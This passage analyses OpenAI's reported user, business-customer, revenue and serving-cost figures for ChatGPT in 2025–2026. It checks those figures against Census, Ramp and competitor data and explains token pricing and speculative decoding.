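| Instagram | 6 October 2010 | 92 | Month |
| Facebook | 4 February 2004 | 103 | Month |

ChatGPT's lead over the social networks is secure, since comparing weekly users could only widen it. TikTok's time also makes its growth look more impressive than it was. The News in Data counts from the launch of the international version, a year after that of its Chinese counterpart, Douyin, and TikTok absorbed the users of another app, Musical.ly, in August 2018.

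Gemini's three-month lead over ChatGPT is much less certain, because it comes from comparing a monthly count with a weekly one. Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, about 42 months after launch, which is almost exactly as long as Gemini took. DataReportal's ratio implies that ChatGPT had already reached that number by October 2025, after about 34 months, which would make it clearly faster than Gemini.

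No such adjustment would put ChatGPT ahead of Meta AI. At the end of July 2024, twenty months after its own launch, ChatGPT had about 200 million weekly users. Even twice that number of monthly users would be well short of a billion. The two may not belong in the same ranking, though, because Meta put its assistant in front of billions of existing users, while OpenAI had no existing users to start from.

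Sensor Tower called ChatGPT the fastest app to reach a billion monthly users, at "roughly three years after launch", Gulf News reported. That timing fits the release of the ChatGPT iPhone app in May 2023, but ChatGPT had been available as a website for almost six months by then. The claim is reasonable for standalone apps, since Meta AI gained most of its users inside other apps and Gemini had only 662 million by Sensor Tower's estimate.

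OpenAI's prediction that it would be the fastest to a billion weekly users is harder to test, because few other companies publish weekly totals. Gemini would have had to reach a billion weekly users by late November 2026 to match ChatGPT's 44 months, and Google has announced no such milestone. Meta AI might have beaten ChatGPT on a weekly count too, but Meta has published only monthly figures for it.

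Some news reports say Facebook took six years to reach a billion users, while The News in Data counts eight and a half. The difference almost certainly comes from the starting date. Mark Zuckerberg launched Facebook for Harvard students in February 2004, and the company opened it to the general public in September 2006. It reached a billion monthly users in September 2012, 103 months after the Harvard launch and six years after the public opening. Six years is arguably the fairer figure to compare with ChatGPT's, since anyone in the countries where OpenAI offered ChatGPT could join from the first day, and ChatGPT was still more than two years faster.

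Facebook also had fewer potential users. About 2.5 billion people used the internet in 2012, so its billion users were around 40 percent of everyone online. By 2026 about 6 billion people were online, and ChatGPT's billion users were about a sixth of them.

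## How two million businesses are counted

OpenAI counts each organisation as one business customer, so a two-person shop adds as much to the total as a bank with 50,000 employees on ChatGPT. The company also reports the number of seats, meaning individual paid places on an organisation's plan, and, less often, the number of developers who use its API. These numbers measure different things, though news reports sometimes treat them as interchangeable. Three invented customers show the difference.

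| Customer | Business customers | Seats | Developers using the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop with two people on ChatGPT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Bank with 50,000 people on ChatGPT | 1 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Software company that pays only for the API | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| **Total** | **3** | **50,002** | **20** |

The bank holds almost all the seats but is only one of the three business customers. If ten more two-person shops signed up, the number of businesses would rise from 3 to 13, while the number of seats would rise by 0.04 percent.

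OpenAI counts developers separately from business customers. In October 2025 Altman told OpenAI's developer conference that four million developers had built with the company's models, and a month later OpenAI announced that it had reached one million business customers. The developer figure is cumulative, so it can include someone who tried the API once in 2023. It can also include hundreds of developers from a single company.

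### Who counts as a business customer

OpenAI's *1 million business customers* (5 November 2025) contains the only definition of a business customer that the company appears to have given. The million included "all organizations that actively pay OpenAI for business use", whether they bought ChatGPT for Work or direct access to the models on the developer platform. ChatGPT for Work was the name for the ChatGPT plans that organisations buy, and is different from ChatGPT Work, the agent that OpenAI launched in July 2026.

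Under this definition a business had to pay to be counted, but a company that paid only for the API qualified even if nobody there had ever opened ChatGPT. The TechRadar headline *OpenAI says it has over a million business customers using ChatGPT* was therefore slightly wrong, although the article gave the definition correctly.

The definition leaves out a lot of business use. It excludes companies whose staff use free accounts or pay for their own Plus subscriptions, and companies that reach the models only through another firm's software. For example, Intercom sells a customer-service agent called Fin that runs on OpenAI's models. Intercom pays OpenAI and is counted once, but the businesses that buy Fin aren't counted.

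OpenAI did not explain whether a freelance programmer who spends a few dollars a month on the API counts as an "organization", or how recently a customer must have paid to be "actively" paying. A large company with ten subsidiaries, each with its own contract, might count once or ten times. The treatment of freelancers could affect the total most, because there are so many of them.

### Two million, then 2.5 million

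On 31 July 2026, OpenAI wrote that its models "reach" more than two million businesses, without mentioning payment. Friar used the same verb for 2.5 million businesses on 8 September. "Reach" can include businesses that use a free product, so the wording allows a broader count than the one from November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a total since.

Steady growth could explain the three totals without a change of definition. If the number of businesses grew at a constant rate from one million on 5 November 2025 to 2.5 million on 8 September 2026, it rose by about 9.5 percent a month. It would have passed two million in late June and reached about 2.2 million by the end of July, which OpenAI could fairly describe as more than two million. The apparent increase of half a million in less than six weeks would then be partly a result of rounding.

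Only the statement of 13 August does not fit the steady rate. In it, OpenAI described its users and businesses as "twice as many as a year ago". That can only describe the businesses, since the number of users had grown much more slowly. But OpenAI had announced its first million businesses only nine months earlier. At the steady rate, it would have had about 780,000 in mid-August 2025 and 2.3 million a year later, which is nearly three times as many rather than twice.

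OpenAI may have reached its first million businesses by August 2025 and waited until November to announce it. It may also have compared two round numbers without checking the dates. It probably does have at least twice as many businesses. The same is probably true of seats, which rose from five million in August 2025 to nine million by the following February, but the "twice as many" sentence does not mention seats.

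### Seats and paying business users

OpenAI seems to have used "seats" and "paying business users" for the same number. In August 2025 it reported five million paying business users, and that month TBPN Digest summarised Friar as giving five million "enterprise seats". The table shows this series beside the number of organisations.

| Date | Organisations | Seats or paying business users |
|---|---|---|
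| February 2025 | | 2 million |
| June 2025 | | 3 million |
| August 2025 | | 5 million |
| November 2025 | More than 1 million | More than 7 million |
| February 2026 | | 9 million |
| July 2026 | More than 2 million | |
| September 2026 | 2.5 million | |

The number of paying business users grew 4.5-fold in the year to February 2026, reaching nine million, while ChatGPT's weekly users slightly more than doubled. Nine million was still only 1 percent of the 900 million weekly users OpenAI was then reporting. OpenAI does not seem to have updated the nine million figure since then.

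In November 2025, business customers had an average of about seven seats each. API-only customers have no seats, so the average was higher among the businesses that used ChatGPT. But a few very large customers also raise the average. A bank with 50,000 seats, for example, has as many seats as about 7,000 average customers combined, so the typical business customer must be small.

An employer pays for a seat whether or not anyone uses it, so seats can grow faster than use. This may have happened with ChatGPT Enterprise, the plan for large organisations. According to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), Enterprise seats rose about ninefold in a year, while weekly messages rose about eightfold and the average worker sent 30 percent more. If "worker" means someone who used ChatGPT, the number of users rose roughly sixfold (8 divided by 1.3), and the share of seats in use would then have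 fallen by about a third. The inputs are rounded and may not cover exactly the same months, but the result is plausible for a period when companies were buying seats for whole departments.

### How use spreads inside a company

In the July post, Friar described a company that starts using AI in one team or for one task and extends it to other departments as the models get better and cheaper. OpenAI has published two sets of data that partly test this description.

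*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied organisations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise between January 2024 and March 2026. Three of the five researchers work for OpenAI, and the other two, from Columbia and Wharton, were paid contractors. They found that the plan's output tokens, the text the models produced, increased sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that had adopted the plan by June 2025, output increased fourfold.

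Total output rose to seven times its June 2025 level, and about half of that growth came from companies that were already customers. The number of business customers would not reflect that half. Growth also sped up in early 2026 for all customers at the same time, however long they had been using the product. This suggests that something changed for everyone, such as the models or the product, in addition to companies gradually learning to use AI.

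Output could have grown because the original team was using ChatGPT more, so to see whether other teams were involved, the researchers looked at job titles in 1,764 organisations six months after each adopted the plan. At the average organisation, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11 percent of weekly users, and executives, founders and partners about 9 percent. Finance and marketing staff made up about 5 percent each, and sales staff about 4 percent. Many of the remaining users had other jobs or titles that the researchers could not classify.

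By that point, use extended well beyond technical teams. But these figures describe a single moment, so they can't show which department started first. They also don't show how common use was within each department, because the researchers did not know how many people each department employed. If marketers are 5 percent of ChatGPT's users and 5 percent of the staff, they use it at the same rate as the staff overall.

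Junior staff used ChatGPT the most, according to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026). Early-career users sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same company, and 13 more than executives.

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* comes closer to showing use spreading from one team to others, because it tracks the coding agent Codex over time. Since February 2026, the number of weekly Codex users at Enterprise customers had grown 108-fold in legal departments, 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, and 26-fold in marketing. In engineering, where Codex started, it had grown only fivefold.

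OpenAI published only the multiples, which give little indication of how many people are involved. If ten lawyers and 10,000 engineers used Codex in February, 108-fold growth among lawyers and fivefold growth among engineers would produce 1,080 lawyers and 50,000 engineers. The multiples are good evidence that other departments were adopting Codex, but not that those departments had caught up with engineering.

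Chatterji and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT and similar tools produced the overwhelming majority of Enterprise output up to March 2026. By June, Codex produced 64 percent of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT. Agents generate much more text than chatbots, so this shift could have happened without most employees changing what they did.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's finding that the gap between its heaviest Enterprise customers and the rest is growing. OpenAI ranks these customers each month by output tokens per active user. In June 2026 the top tenth produced 8.3 times as many tokens per user as the middle tenth, up from 2.6 times in January. Because the ranking is monthly, the top tenth in June may not be the same companies as in January. A few programmers giving Codex very long jobs could also put a company in the top tenth, even if nobody else there used it.

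Spending data from outside OpenAI suggest that engineering still dominates. Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, can see what its customers spend on AI. Kharazian (2026) found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the October AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service's share rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October. The two sources are compatible, because a lawyer who gives Codex one small job a week counts as a weekly user but adds very little to spending.

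### What official surveys find

The U.S. Census Bureau runs the largest regular survey of AI use by American businesses. Every two weeks it sends questions to 200,000 businesses from a pool of 1.2 million, so each business answers once every twelve weeks. The Bureau asks whether the business used AI in any of its functions during the previous two weeks, but that question does not cover the supplier or payment.

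The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of businesses using AI at 17 to 20 percent between December 2025 and early May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the consultancy Kent Applied's chart of the Bureau's results, shows the share rising from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026.

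Large companies are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six most recent surveys and found that 40.7 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3 percent of those with one to four. The adoption rate therefore depends on whether one counts businesses or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a paper based on the same survey, estimates that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but that those firms employed 32 percent of workers. More than half of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions.

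Earlier Census figures are not safely comparable with recent ones because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". Many businesses that used it for marketing or accounts would have answered no. The share of large companies answering yes rose from about 12 percent in September 2025 to about 30 percent by February 2026, but much of that increase must come from the new wording. The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order. It is too early to know whether that has affected the answers.

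Surveys of executives produce much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 percent of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, while most businesses in the Census are tiny.

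Use can also be very light. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

### Card spending and the competition with Anthropic

The Ramp AI Index is more useful for comparing suppliers, because it tracks which companies businesses pay. Benaich notes that it covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts a business as an AI customer if it paid anything for an AI product during the month. In October 2026, 56.8 percent of Ramp's customers paid for AI of some kind, with 44.8 percent paying Anthropic, 40.6 percent OpenAI and 6.3 percent SpaceXAI.

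A year earlier, in October 2025, OpenAI had been far ahead, with 35.8 percent to Anthropic's 14.3 percent, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that Anthropic overtook it in April 2026, by 34.4 to 32.3 percent. Ramp later changed how it tracks suppliers, as it announced in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, so OpenAI's higher share since the summer may not mean that it won back customers. Anthropic has kept its lead under the new method.

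Anthropic seems to have gained most of these customers without taking them from OpenAI. The two companies' shares in October add up to 85.4 percent, but only 56.8 percent of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 percent paid both companies. That is at least seven in ten of OpenAI's customers on Ramp, so adding the two companies' customer totals would count many businesses twice.

In March 2026 OpenAI called ChatGPT's consumer reach "a powerful distribution channel into the workplace", since people who use it at home already know how to use it at work. Ramp's data suggest that this advantage is limited. Claude has far fewer users than ChatGPT, yet more of Ramp's customers pay for Anthropic's products. Familiarity may help OpenAI sell ordinary ChatGPT seats, but engineering teams account for most of the spending and can easily compare coding tools themselves.

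Ramp's customers are not typical American businesses. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) opens by saying that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September, but this is true only of businesses that use Ramp. The Census Bureau found a rate less than half as high at about the same time, even though it also counts free tools. A company that manages its spending through a financial technology firm is probably more willing than most to try new software.

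The St. Louis Fed points out that the index also misses free tools and AI features inside other software. It is particularly likely to undercount use of Google's AI, because Google includes Gemini in the office software many businesses already buy. Only 4.5 percent of Ramp's customers paid Google for AI in January 2026, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. Far more of them probably used Gemini. Businesses that buy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through a cloud provider may also be hard to identify, because they pay the provider.

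A business that pays $20 counts the same in Ramp's percentages as one that pays $2 million. Kharazian found that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. A supplier could therefore lose thousands of small customers with little effect on its revenue, or lose most of its revenue while keeping nearly all its customers.

### Why OpenAI's total grew faster than American adoption

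OpenAI's count of businesses rose by 150 percent between November 2025 and September 2026, much faster than the growth in either outside source. Over almost the same period, the share of American businesses using any AI rose by about 42 percent in the Census survey. OpenAI's share of Ramp's customers rose by 13 percent in the year to October, and the change of method may explain some of that.

The United States has roughly six million businesses with employees, so the Census figures imply that about 440,000 more of them were using AI by October 2026. Even if all 440,000 had become OpenAI customers, they would make up less than a third of the 1.5 million businesses OpenAI added worldwide.

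Other countries could account for much of the rest, since most of ChatGPT's users live outside the United States. Much of it could also come from self-employed people, whom the Census survey leaves out because they have no employees, or from businesses that moved from free to paid accounts. OpenAI has not published a breakdown of its business customers by country or size, so outsiders can't check any of these explanations.

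OpenAI may also now be counting businesses that don't pay. The gap between its growth and the American figures is a better reason to suspect this than the word "reach" alone, but it isn't strong evidence, because rapid growth abroad would produce the same gap. Unless OpenAI repeats its November 2025 definition, only the first million are known to be paying customers.

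## How users become revenue

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up almost 50 percent from the second, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The money comes from individual subscriptions, advertising, business plans and the API, and each source grows for different reasons.

| Source of revenue | Who pays | For what | What makes it grow |
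|---|---|---|---|
| Individual subscriptions | The user | A monthly plan | More users, a larger share who pay, dearer plans |
| Advertising | The advertiser | Mostly clicks or sales | More users who see ads, more ads each, higher prices |
| Business plans | The employer | Seats, plus charges for heavy use | More staff with seats, more work per person |
| API | The developer | Tokens | More text, however many people are behind it |

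A new free user can add to advertising revenue immediately and to subscription revenue by upgrading. They add to the other two revenue sources only if an employer or a developer decides to buy.

### Individual subscriptions

OpenAI limits use of the free version of ChatGPT and charges for higher limits and extra features. The cheapest paid plan, Go, costs $8 a month and carries advertising, while Plus costs $20. In September 2026 OpenAI added a plan at $500 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). Dots are assistants that take on continuing jobs, such as watching for a rise in someone's internet bill. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists them for Plus, Pro and the business plans, but not for Free or Go, so they give people a reason to upgrade.

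In February 2026, OpenAI had more than 50 million subscribers, about 5.6 percent of its 900 million weekly users. On 2 December, it told reporters that more than 100 million of its 1.2 billion weekly users were paying, or about 8.3 percent. Prime's *Число платных подписчиков ChatGPT превысило 100 миллионов* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's report of the briefing, concludes that the number of subscribers doubled.

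The true increase was smaller, because the two figures cover different plans. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans* (Kowalski, 2026) notes that February's 50 million included only consumers. The December figure also includes business subscriptions, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026), which cites Business Insider. OpenAI had over 9 million paying business users in February, Search Engine Land reported, so the comparable total for that month is about 59 million, or 6.6 percent of weekly users. On that basis, the number of paying users rose by about 70 percent in nine months.

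OpenAI has not said how many of the 100 million are individuals. If business seats doubled after February to 18 million, about 82 million individuals were paying, or 6.8 percent of weekly users. If seats tripled, the individual share was about 6.1 percent. Either way, the individual share rose much less than comparing 5.6 percent with 8.3 percent would suggest.

Both shares are also slightly too high, because some subscribers don't open ChatGPT in a given week and so aren't weekly users.

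OpenAI forecast 122 million consumer subscribers for 2026, mainly because of the $8 plan, according to Muppidi's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*. It will almost certainly miss that number, since it had just over 100 million subscribers in early December, including business users. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expects to Have 220 Million Paid Subscribers by 2030* gives the company's longer-term forecast.

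### Advertising

OpenAI shows ads to people on the Free and Go plans. If someone asks ChatGPT to help plan a kitchen renovation, its advertising system uses the conversation to pick a relevant ad, perhaps for worktops, from those that advertisers have bid to show. In some countries, and if the user's settings allow it, the system can also draw on the person's wider use of ChatGPT. OpenAI says that it labels each ad, keeps it separate from the answer and does not let advertisers influence answers or see private conversations.

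In most campaigns, the advertiser bids for clicks or for an outcome such as a sale. The advertiser can find out whether a click led to a sale by putting a small piece of OpenAI's code on its website or by sending OpenAI its sales data from its own computers.

In a hypothetical example, an advertiser pays $2 a click and people click on one ad in a hundred. OpenAI then earns $20 for every thousand ads it shows, or two cents per ad. A user who sees three ads a week brings in about $3 a year. OpenAI can raise that by showing more ads, choosing ads that people are more likely to click on, or attracting advertisers who will pay more.

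OpenAI's advertising pilot passed $100 million of annualised revenue in under six weeks, and on 31 August OpenAI announced that the business had reached $1 billion in less than 200 days. At first OpenAI sold the ads through its own staff, agencies and partners. In May it opened a self-service site, Ads Manager, which let small businesses buy them too. By the end of August OpenAI had tens of thousands of advertisers and was selling ads in more than 40 countries.

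Annualised revenue of $1 billion is about $83 million a month. If monthly revenue climbed steadily from zero to that level, OpenAI had earned around $270 million by then.

By early December the annualised figure was $3 billion, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (Park, 2026), a Korean news report citing The Wall Street Journal. That is about $2.70 a year for each of the roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (Huxiu, 2026), a critical article on a Chinese business site, reports that advertising still brings in only about 6 percent of OpenAI's revenue.

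### Business plans and the API

Employers pay for each seat and can pay extra for heavy use. In January Friar said OpenAI had added usage-based pricing to its workplace subscriptions so that the bill would rise with the amount of work done. Usage-based pricing matters more as companies adopt agents, which produce far more text than chatbots.

In March, OpenAI's API processed more than 15 billion tokens a minute, a rate of about 7.9 quadrillion a year. At that volume, every ten cents in the average price per million tokens adds about $790 million to annual revenue.

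OpenAI counts revenue from its business plans and the API as enterprise revenue. This made up about 40 percent of total revenue at the start of 2026. In March, OpenAI put the share at more than 40 percent and expected enterprise revenue to match consumer revenue by the end of the year. It did so months earlier. On 14 August, Friar told shareholders that most revenue now came from business customers, according to iFeng's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), which relays CNBC.

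In a November interview with The Wall Street Journal, Friar described the split as half and half. She also said that enterprise revenue had doubled from the second quarter to the third, while consumer revenue had grown by 20 percent. Yang (2026) relays the interview in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*.

Those growth rates make it possible to check the split. Let e be the enterprise share in the second quarter. If total revenue grew by 49 percent, from $6.7 billion to $10 billion, then:

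2e + 1.2(1 − e) = 1.49

This gives e ≈ 0.36 and an enterprise share of about 49 percent in the third quarter. The 49 percent agrees with Friar's figure. The 0.36 is a little low, since OpenAI had already reported more than 40 percent in March, but the difference disappears if enterprise revenue grew by 90 percent and Friar rounded up. The August statement probably referred to the latest month, or to a share close enough to round to half.

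Reports of July's growth are harder to reconcile. According to iFeng, OpenAI's slides showed consumer revenue up 20 percent on June and enterprise revenue up 32 percent. But Yang Chen's *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%* reports that Friar, at a Goldman Sachs conference, gave 20 percent as the growth of the whole company. If so, consumer revenue grew by only about 12 percent, which fits better with consumer growth of 20 percent over the entire quarter.

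Friar credited the enterprise growth to products for coding and cybersecurity, and said companies were starting to adopt assistants such as dots. Products for small and medium-sized businesses grew more in the third quarter than in the previous six quarters combined.

### Revenue per weekly user

In March 2026 OpenAI was earning $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year, and had 900 million weekly users. That is about $27 a year per user. The table repeats the calculation for other dates, using the nearest user total OpenAI had announced.

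| Date | Annualised revenue | Weekly users | Revenue per weekly user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | 100 million | $20 |
| 2024 | $6 billion | 300 million | $20 |
| 2025 | More than $20 billion | About 900 million | $22 |
| March 2026 | $24 billion | More than 900 million | $27 |
| August 2026 | More than $40 billion | More than 1 billion | $40 |
| End of September 2026 | About $50 billion | 1.2 billion | $42 |
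| End of November 2026 | About $50 billion | More than 1.2 billion | $42 |

Until the end of 2025, revenue and users grew at almost the same pace, so the number of users was a good guide to revenue. This was no longer true in 2026, when revenue doubled between March and September while the number of users rose by a third.

Most of the increase in revenue per weekly user came from businesses. In March, consumer revenue was a little under 60 percent of the total, or about $16 per weekly user, and enterprise revenue was about $11. At the end of November, the two were evenly split at about $21 each, so consumer revenue per user had risen by roughly 30 percent and enterprise revenue per user had almost doubled.

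Subscriptions bring in most of the consumer half of OpenAI's revenue, about $22 billion a year if that half also includes the $3 billion from advertising. With 82 million individual subscribers, one of the possible totals above, that is about $270 each per year, or $22 a month. Many subscribers pay only $8 a month, so others must pay well over $20. On these figures, a subscriber brings in about a hundred times as much as a free user who sees ads. If 1 percent of free users subscribed at the average price, OpenAI would earn about as much from them as it does from advertising.

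These sums are only as reliable as the annualised totals behind them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, notes that companies can annualise revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day, and that OpenAI declined to explain its method. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, OpenAI combines its income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its other products over a year, which would make part of the $50 billion a forecast.

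In *Scoop*, an Axios article of 29 September, Mills (2026) put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion, much higher than the $50 billion that OpenAI gave investors. The higher figure can't be September's revenue multiplied by twelve, because September would then account for $5.8 billion of the quarter's $10 billion, leaving $4.2 billion for July and August together. That is less per month than OpenAI earned in the second quarter, even though Friar reported strong growth in July. The $50 billion figure leaves about $2.9 billion each for July and August, which is plausible. Axios's sources may have included contracts that had not yet started, or meant the total that OpenAI expected by the end of the year.

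### The dispute over free users

In July Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, argued that OpenAI earns too little from its users. *OpenAI: Waiting for $1 Trillion* (Rolfes, 2026) attributes the company's weak scores for business quality to one problem, the gap between its roughly 900 million weekly users and its annualised revenue of about $25 billion. In his view, OpenAI turned to advertising and to shopping deals with Shopify and Stripe because too few people were subscribing.

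Friar answered this kind of criticism in September without naming any critics. She said that free access, paid for by advertising, "helps people discover where AI is useful", and that customers can then spend more as they get more out of it. OpenAI also sees its consumer audience as a way into workplaces, calling it "the front door for enterprise usage".

The subscription figures give OpenAI some support. The share of ChatGPT users who pay rose from 6.6 to 8.3 percent in nine months, while the product added 300 million weekly users. Growth like that might have lowered the share, since the newest users are often the most casual and many live in poorer countries. Still, more than nine in ten users pay nothing, and OpenAI needed a cheaper plan to reach 8.3 percent.

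Advertising revenue tripled in about three months after OpenAI announced the first billion, and no other part of the company is known to have grown so fast. But if every free user brings in $2.70 a year, another 100 million would add $270 million before the cost of serving them, or about half of one percent of OpenAI's revenue. Growth in free users will matter much more if OpenAI can earn several times as much from each one, which it has only been trying to do since early 2026.

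The claim about workplaces has the least evidence. Enterprise revenue doubled in the third quarter, but Friar attributed this to particular products, not to staff who already knew ChatGPT. OpenAI has not published how many of its business customers began with employees using the free version.

Anthropic's results show that a company can earn more than OpenAI with far fewer users. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's. Annualised, that is about $68 billion, or $277 for each of the 245 million monthly users that Sensor Tower estimated for Claude in May, compared with $42 per user for OpenAI.

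The gap is partly due to accounting. Dina notes that Anthropic counts sales made through cloud companies as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales. Claude has also gained users since May. But even if Claude's users had doubled by the third quarter, and Anthropic's revenue were reduced by the 30 percent Rolfes uses to compare the two companies, Anthropic would still earn about $97 per user, more than twice as much as OpenAI.

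Friar seems to have taken a lesson from this, saying in the November interview that Anthropic's success had shown the value of selling through cloud companies, which OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had made difficult. A customer who buys a model through a cloud company may have no connection with ChatGPT.

#### Missed revenue targets

OpenAI's revenue stopped growing, at least temporarily, after a strong third quarter. Annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's internal target, according to Forlini's account of a Wall Street Journal report. Park adds that neither individuals nor companies had increased their spending as much as OpenAI expected. The Journal's sources partly blamed the shortfall on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released on 17 November.

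That can't be the whole explanation, because revenue had been flat since the end of September and GPT-6.2 was on sale for only the last two weeks of the period. Competition is another likely cause. Forlini mentions Anthropic's hold on business customers and the good reception of Google's latest model, though that model also came out too late to explain October.

The size of the shortfall matches an earlier report. Huxiu writes that in October OpenAI expected at least $70 billion of annualised revenue by the end of the year. Growing from $50 billion to $70 billion in three months required about 12 percent growth a month, which would have brought the figure to about $63 billion by the end of November. The actual figure was 20 percent lower, so OpenAI would have to grow by 40 percent in December to reach $70 billion on time.

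OpenAI replied that it is "still in the very early stages" of realising the technology's economic potential. A spokesperson pointed to advertising and cybersecurity as growing businesses.

ChatGPT's user total also seems to have grown little in those two months, so they are a poor test of whether more users bring in more money. March to August is a better test. Revenue rose by about two-thirds in that period while the number of users rose by only about a tenth, which supports the critics' view that user growth is a weak guide to OpenAI's income. Free users can still lead to revenue, however, since most individual subscribers presumably started as free users.

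Greg Brockman told staff to put "time-discounted revenue" ahead of active users, according to Huxiu. The name suggests an estimate of what customers will spend over several years, with later income counting for less. By that measure, a free user matters only as far as OpenAI expects to earn from them through ads, a subscription or sales to their employer.

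## What it costs to serve a billion users

The cost of running ChatGPT depends mainly on the size of its models and how much text they process. The number of users is a poor guide to that cost, because one person who gives an agent a long programming job can use as much computing power as hundreds of people who each ask a question.

### From a message to a bill

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how to remove a wine stain. OpenAI's software chooses a data centre by location, spare capacity and type of chip, then sends the message there, according to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026). (This engineering post, published on 29 July, two days before Friar's, already mentions 1 billion active users.) At the data centre, the software picks one of many running copies of the model.

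The chips then process the whole input at once, including the question, any earlier conversation and OpenAI's own instructions. They store the intermediate results in a cache to avoid recomputing them. After that, they produce the answer one token at a time, with another pass through the model for each one. This helps explain why OpenAI charges six times as much for output tokens as for input tokens on all three GPT-5.6 models.

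An exchange with 500 tokens of input and a 400-token answer costs about 0.06 cents at the July price of Luna, the smallest model. The same exchange costs 1.45 cents, or 25 times as much, on Sol, the largest model, which is priced at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026). These are prices for developers, not OpenAI's own costs, but a larger model does need more computing for every token.

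Altman said in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours of electricity. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published energy estimates, reports that AI chips accounted for 58 percent of the energy in Google's measurements of its own service. If the chips' share was the same at OpenAI and each chip drew 600 watts, the query took about 1.2 seconds of one chip's time. In practice, several chips work on an answer for longer than that while also handling other people's requests.

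At the American household price of about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, 0.34 watt-hours costs 0.006 cents, a tenth of the price of the exchange on Luna and less than half a percent of the price on Sol. The comparison is rough because neither model existed when Altman gave his figure, but electricity is clearly a small part of the bill, and chips and data centres cost much more.

Each request costs less to serve when many requests share the same chips. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that energy efficiency improved 3.2-fold in tests when the load rose from 1 to 16 requests a second. A popular service can therefore serve extra users cheaply until its chips are full, but then it has to add capacity.

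### Why one agent task can cost as much as many messages

An agent calls the model again after every step, such as opening a file or running a test. OpenAI gives the example of a task with 30 model requests. Each request includes the instructions and the history of the task so far, so the input keeps growing.

Suppose the first of 30 requests has 10,000 input tokens, each later request has 1,000 more than the one before, and the model writes 300 tokens per request. The total is 735,000 input tokens and 9,000 output tokens, which would cost $3.95 at Sol's prices, about 270 times as much as the question about the wine stain.

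Caching lowers the cost, because only 39,000 of the input tokens are new and OpenAI charges 90 percent less for input it has already processed and stored. It charges 25 percent extra to store new input. At those rates, the task costs about 86 cents, or roughly 60 times as much as the question. To make the most of the cache, OpenAI's agent software adds new material only at the end of the history, because a change near the beginning would require the model to reprocess everything after it.

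Codex accounted for 64 percent of Enterprise customers' output tokens in June, and most ChatGPT users never open Codex. Friar's figure of 99.8 percent for its share "across OpenAI" therefore does not measure how much of customers' use comes from agents.

### The efficiency claims and price cuts of July 2026

According to Friar's July post, GPT-5.6 Sol helped OpenAI's engineers cut the full cost of serving customers by 20 percent, largely by rewriting kernels, the code that carries out a model's arithmetic on the chips. Friar also credits the model with helping to make token generation more than 15 percent more efficient by improving a technique called speculative decoding.

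In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, replaces that one with its own, and the process repeats. The large model can check four tokens at once in far less time than it would take to generate them one by one.

The saving depends on how often the large model accepts the draft. If it accepts each token with probability a, and the small model drafts four at a time, one pass of the large model produces on average:

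1 + a + a² + a³ + a⁴ tokens

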